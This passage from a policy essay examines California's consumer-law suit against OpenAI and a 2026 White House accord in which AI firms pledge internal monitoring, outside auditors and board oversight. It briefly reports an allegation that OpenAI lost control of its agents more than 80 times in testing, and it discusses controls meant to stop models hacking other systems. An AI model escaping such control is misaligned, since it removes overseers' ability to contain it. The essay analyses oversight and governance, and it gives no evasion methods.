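The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The choice makes sense because the Unfair Competition Law is decades old and courts know how to apply it, whereas nobody has tested SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but there can be many violations. If a court decided that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million, far more than SB 53 allows for one breach. Courts have wide discretion over both the count and the amount. The nuisance claim doesn't require a promise, since it rests on the danger to the public.

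A statement about the present is easier to challenge under consumer law than a promise about the future. "We monitor our models constantly" is either true or false on the day a firm publishes it. But a firm can sincerely sign "We commit to testing our models" and later fail to do so, and a court would then have to decide whether the signature itself misled anyone. Most of the 2023 White House text is about future conduct, so consumer law probably protects the public better against firms' later claims about their pledges than against the pledges themselves.

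The case has also revealed information that the pledges didn't. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In 2023 the company had promised to share information about risks with governments, but Bonta accuses it of answering subpoenas with little beyond public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the state has struggled to get the details even with legal powers, and a voluntary promise was unlikely to produce them.

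These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit. Barmann quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, saying that the case "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported break-ins. But it is a weak defence against the claim about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI told people.

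Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued five firms at once under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as defendants. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That would be something like the pause that these firms promised in Seoul and later weakened. A court could easily refuse such an ambitious request even if it agreed that the firms had acted unlawfully.

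### The White House accord

All five of those firms had signed a new pledge six weeks before. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is dated 29 September 2026, two years to the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and one year after he signed SB 53. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts it at under 400 words. As Mascellino sets out its terms, each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

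1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

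Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both would presumably have signed if doing so looked good and had no drawbacks. Perhaps they thought the accord was meant for other sorts of firm, or saw an outside auditor as a real burden.

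The accord has no penalty for violations, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, although the accord requires outside auditors to do so.

Supporters presented the accord as a first step by an industry that takes the problem seriously. Zuckerberg called it a start, and Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, AP, 2026).

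Critics mostly wanted someone outside the companies to be in charge. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to answer to a federal agency rather than company leaders. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, replied that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates pointed out that those laws apply only after harm has occurred.

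The accord's origins make forestalling and capture more plausible. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about the accord at a White House state dinner the week before, and Stan describes reports that he then drafted it. Meta had opposed SB 1047 and was spending heavily on state elections. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms hadn't done enough to prevent serious damage. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said an earlier set of legislative proposals had been "rendered obsolete".

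The account of Zuckerberg's role relies on unnamed sources, and any accord needs someone to write the first draft. This accord also went further than anything Meta had accepted before. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits, but in 2026 all three promised to hire an outside auditor. The hacking incidents in between may have changed their minds. The voluntary commitment is also much less demanding, because each firm picks its auditor and decides how much to show it, and nobody has to publish the findings. California passed a law on standards for AI audits in the same month as the accord, so firms may soon lose some of that freedom.

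### What should happen by the new deadlines

The September text had no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after a meeting between the six firms and the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

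These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, and the three explanations of why firms pledge differ in what they predict:

| | Signalling | Cheap talk | Forestalling or capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December: team, auditor, roadmap | Careful firms name the auditor and publish what it can see; careless firms are late or evasive | Nearly all announce on time, with few details and a vague roadmap | All six announce on time and make sure that Congress notices |
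| 31 January: standards, board meeting | Some firms adopt standards that slow their own work | The standards describe what firms already do, and inconvenient meetings slip | The standards are strict enough to impress lawmakers |
| Afterwards | Firms act on bad audit findings, even at a price | Audits stay private and change nothing expensive | Effort rises and falls with the chance of a law, and firms offer the accord as a substitute or a template for one |

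An observer will learn very little from a firm announcing a team and an auditor on time, because that is consistent with every column of the table. All six firms had also published a safety framework by roughly the Seoul deadline, and all six will probably announce something by 31 December. An observer would learn more from a firm that missed the date than from the five that met it, because a promise this easy to check should be the hardest kind to break.

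The auditors' terms will be more informative than whether a company hires an auditor. Anthropic has already given METR staff desks and company hardware, so hiring an auditor may require little change there, and Anthropic's compliance would largely be a selection effect.

Nvidia has further to go because its framework, in METR's December 2025 comparison, had no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no conditions for halting deployment. If Nvidia gives an auditor real access by the new year, that will be stronger evidence that the accord had an effect than anything Anthropic does.

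Forestalling regulation is the easiest of the three motives to check in January, when a new Congress takes office. If a binding bill advances, firms that signed to prevent one are likely to put more effort into the accord, and some will cite it as proof that the bill is unnecessary. If the bill stalls, those firms are likely to deliver their standards late or with little substance, whereas a careful firm would do the same work in either case.
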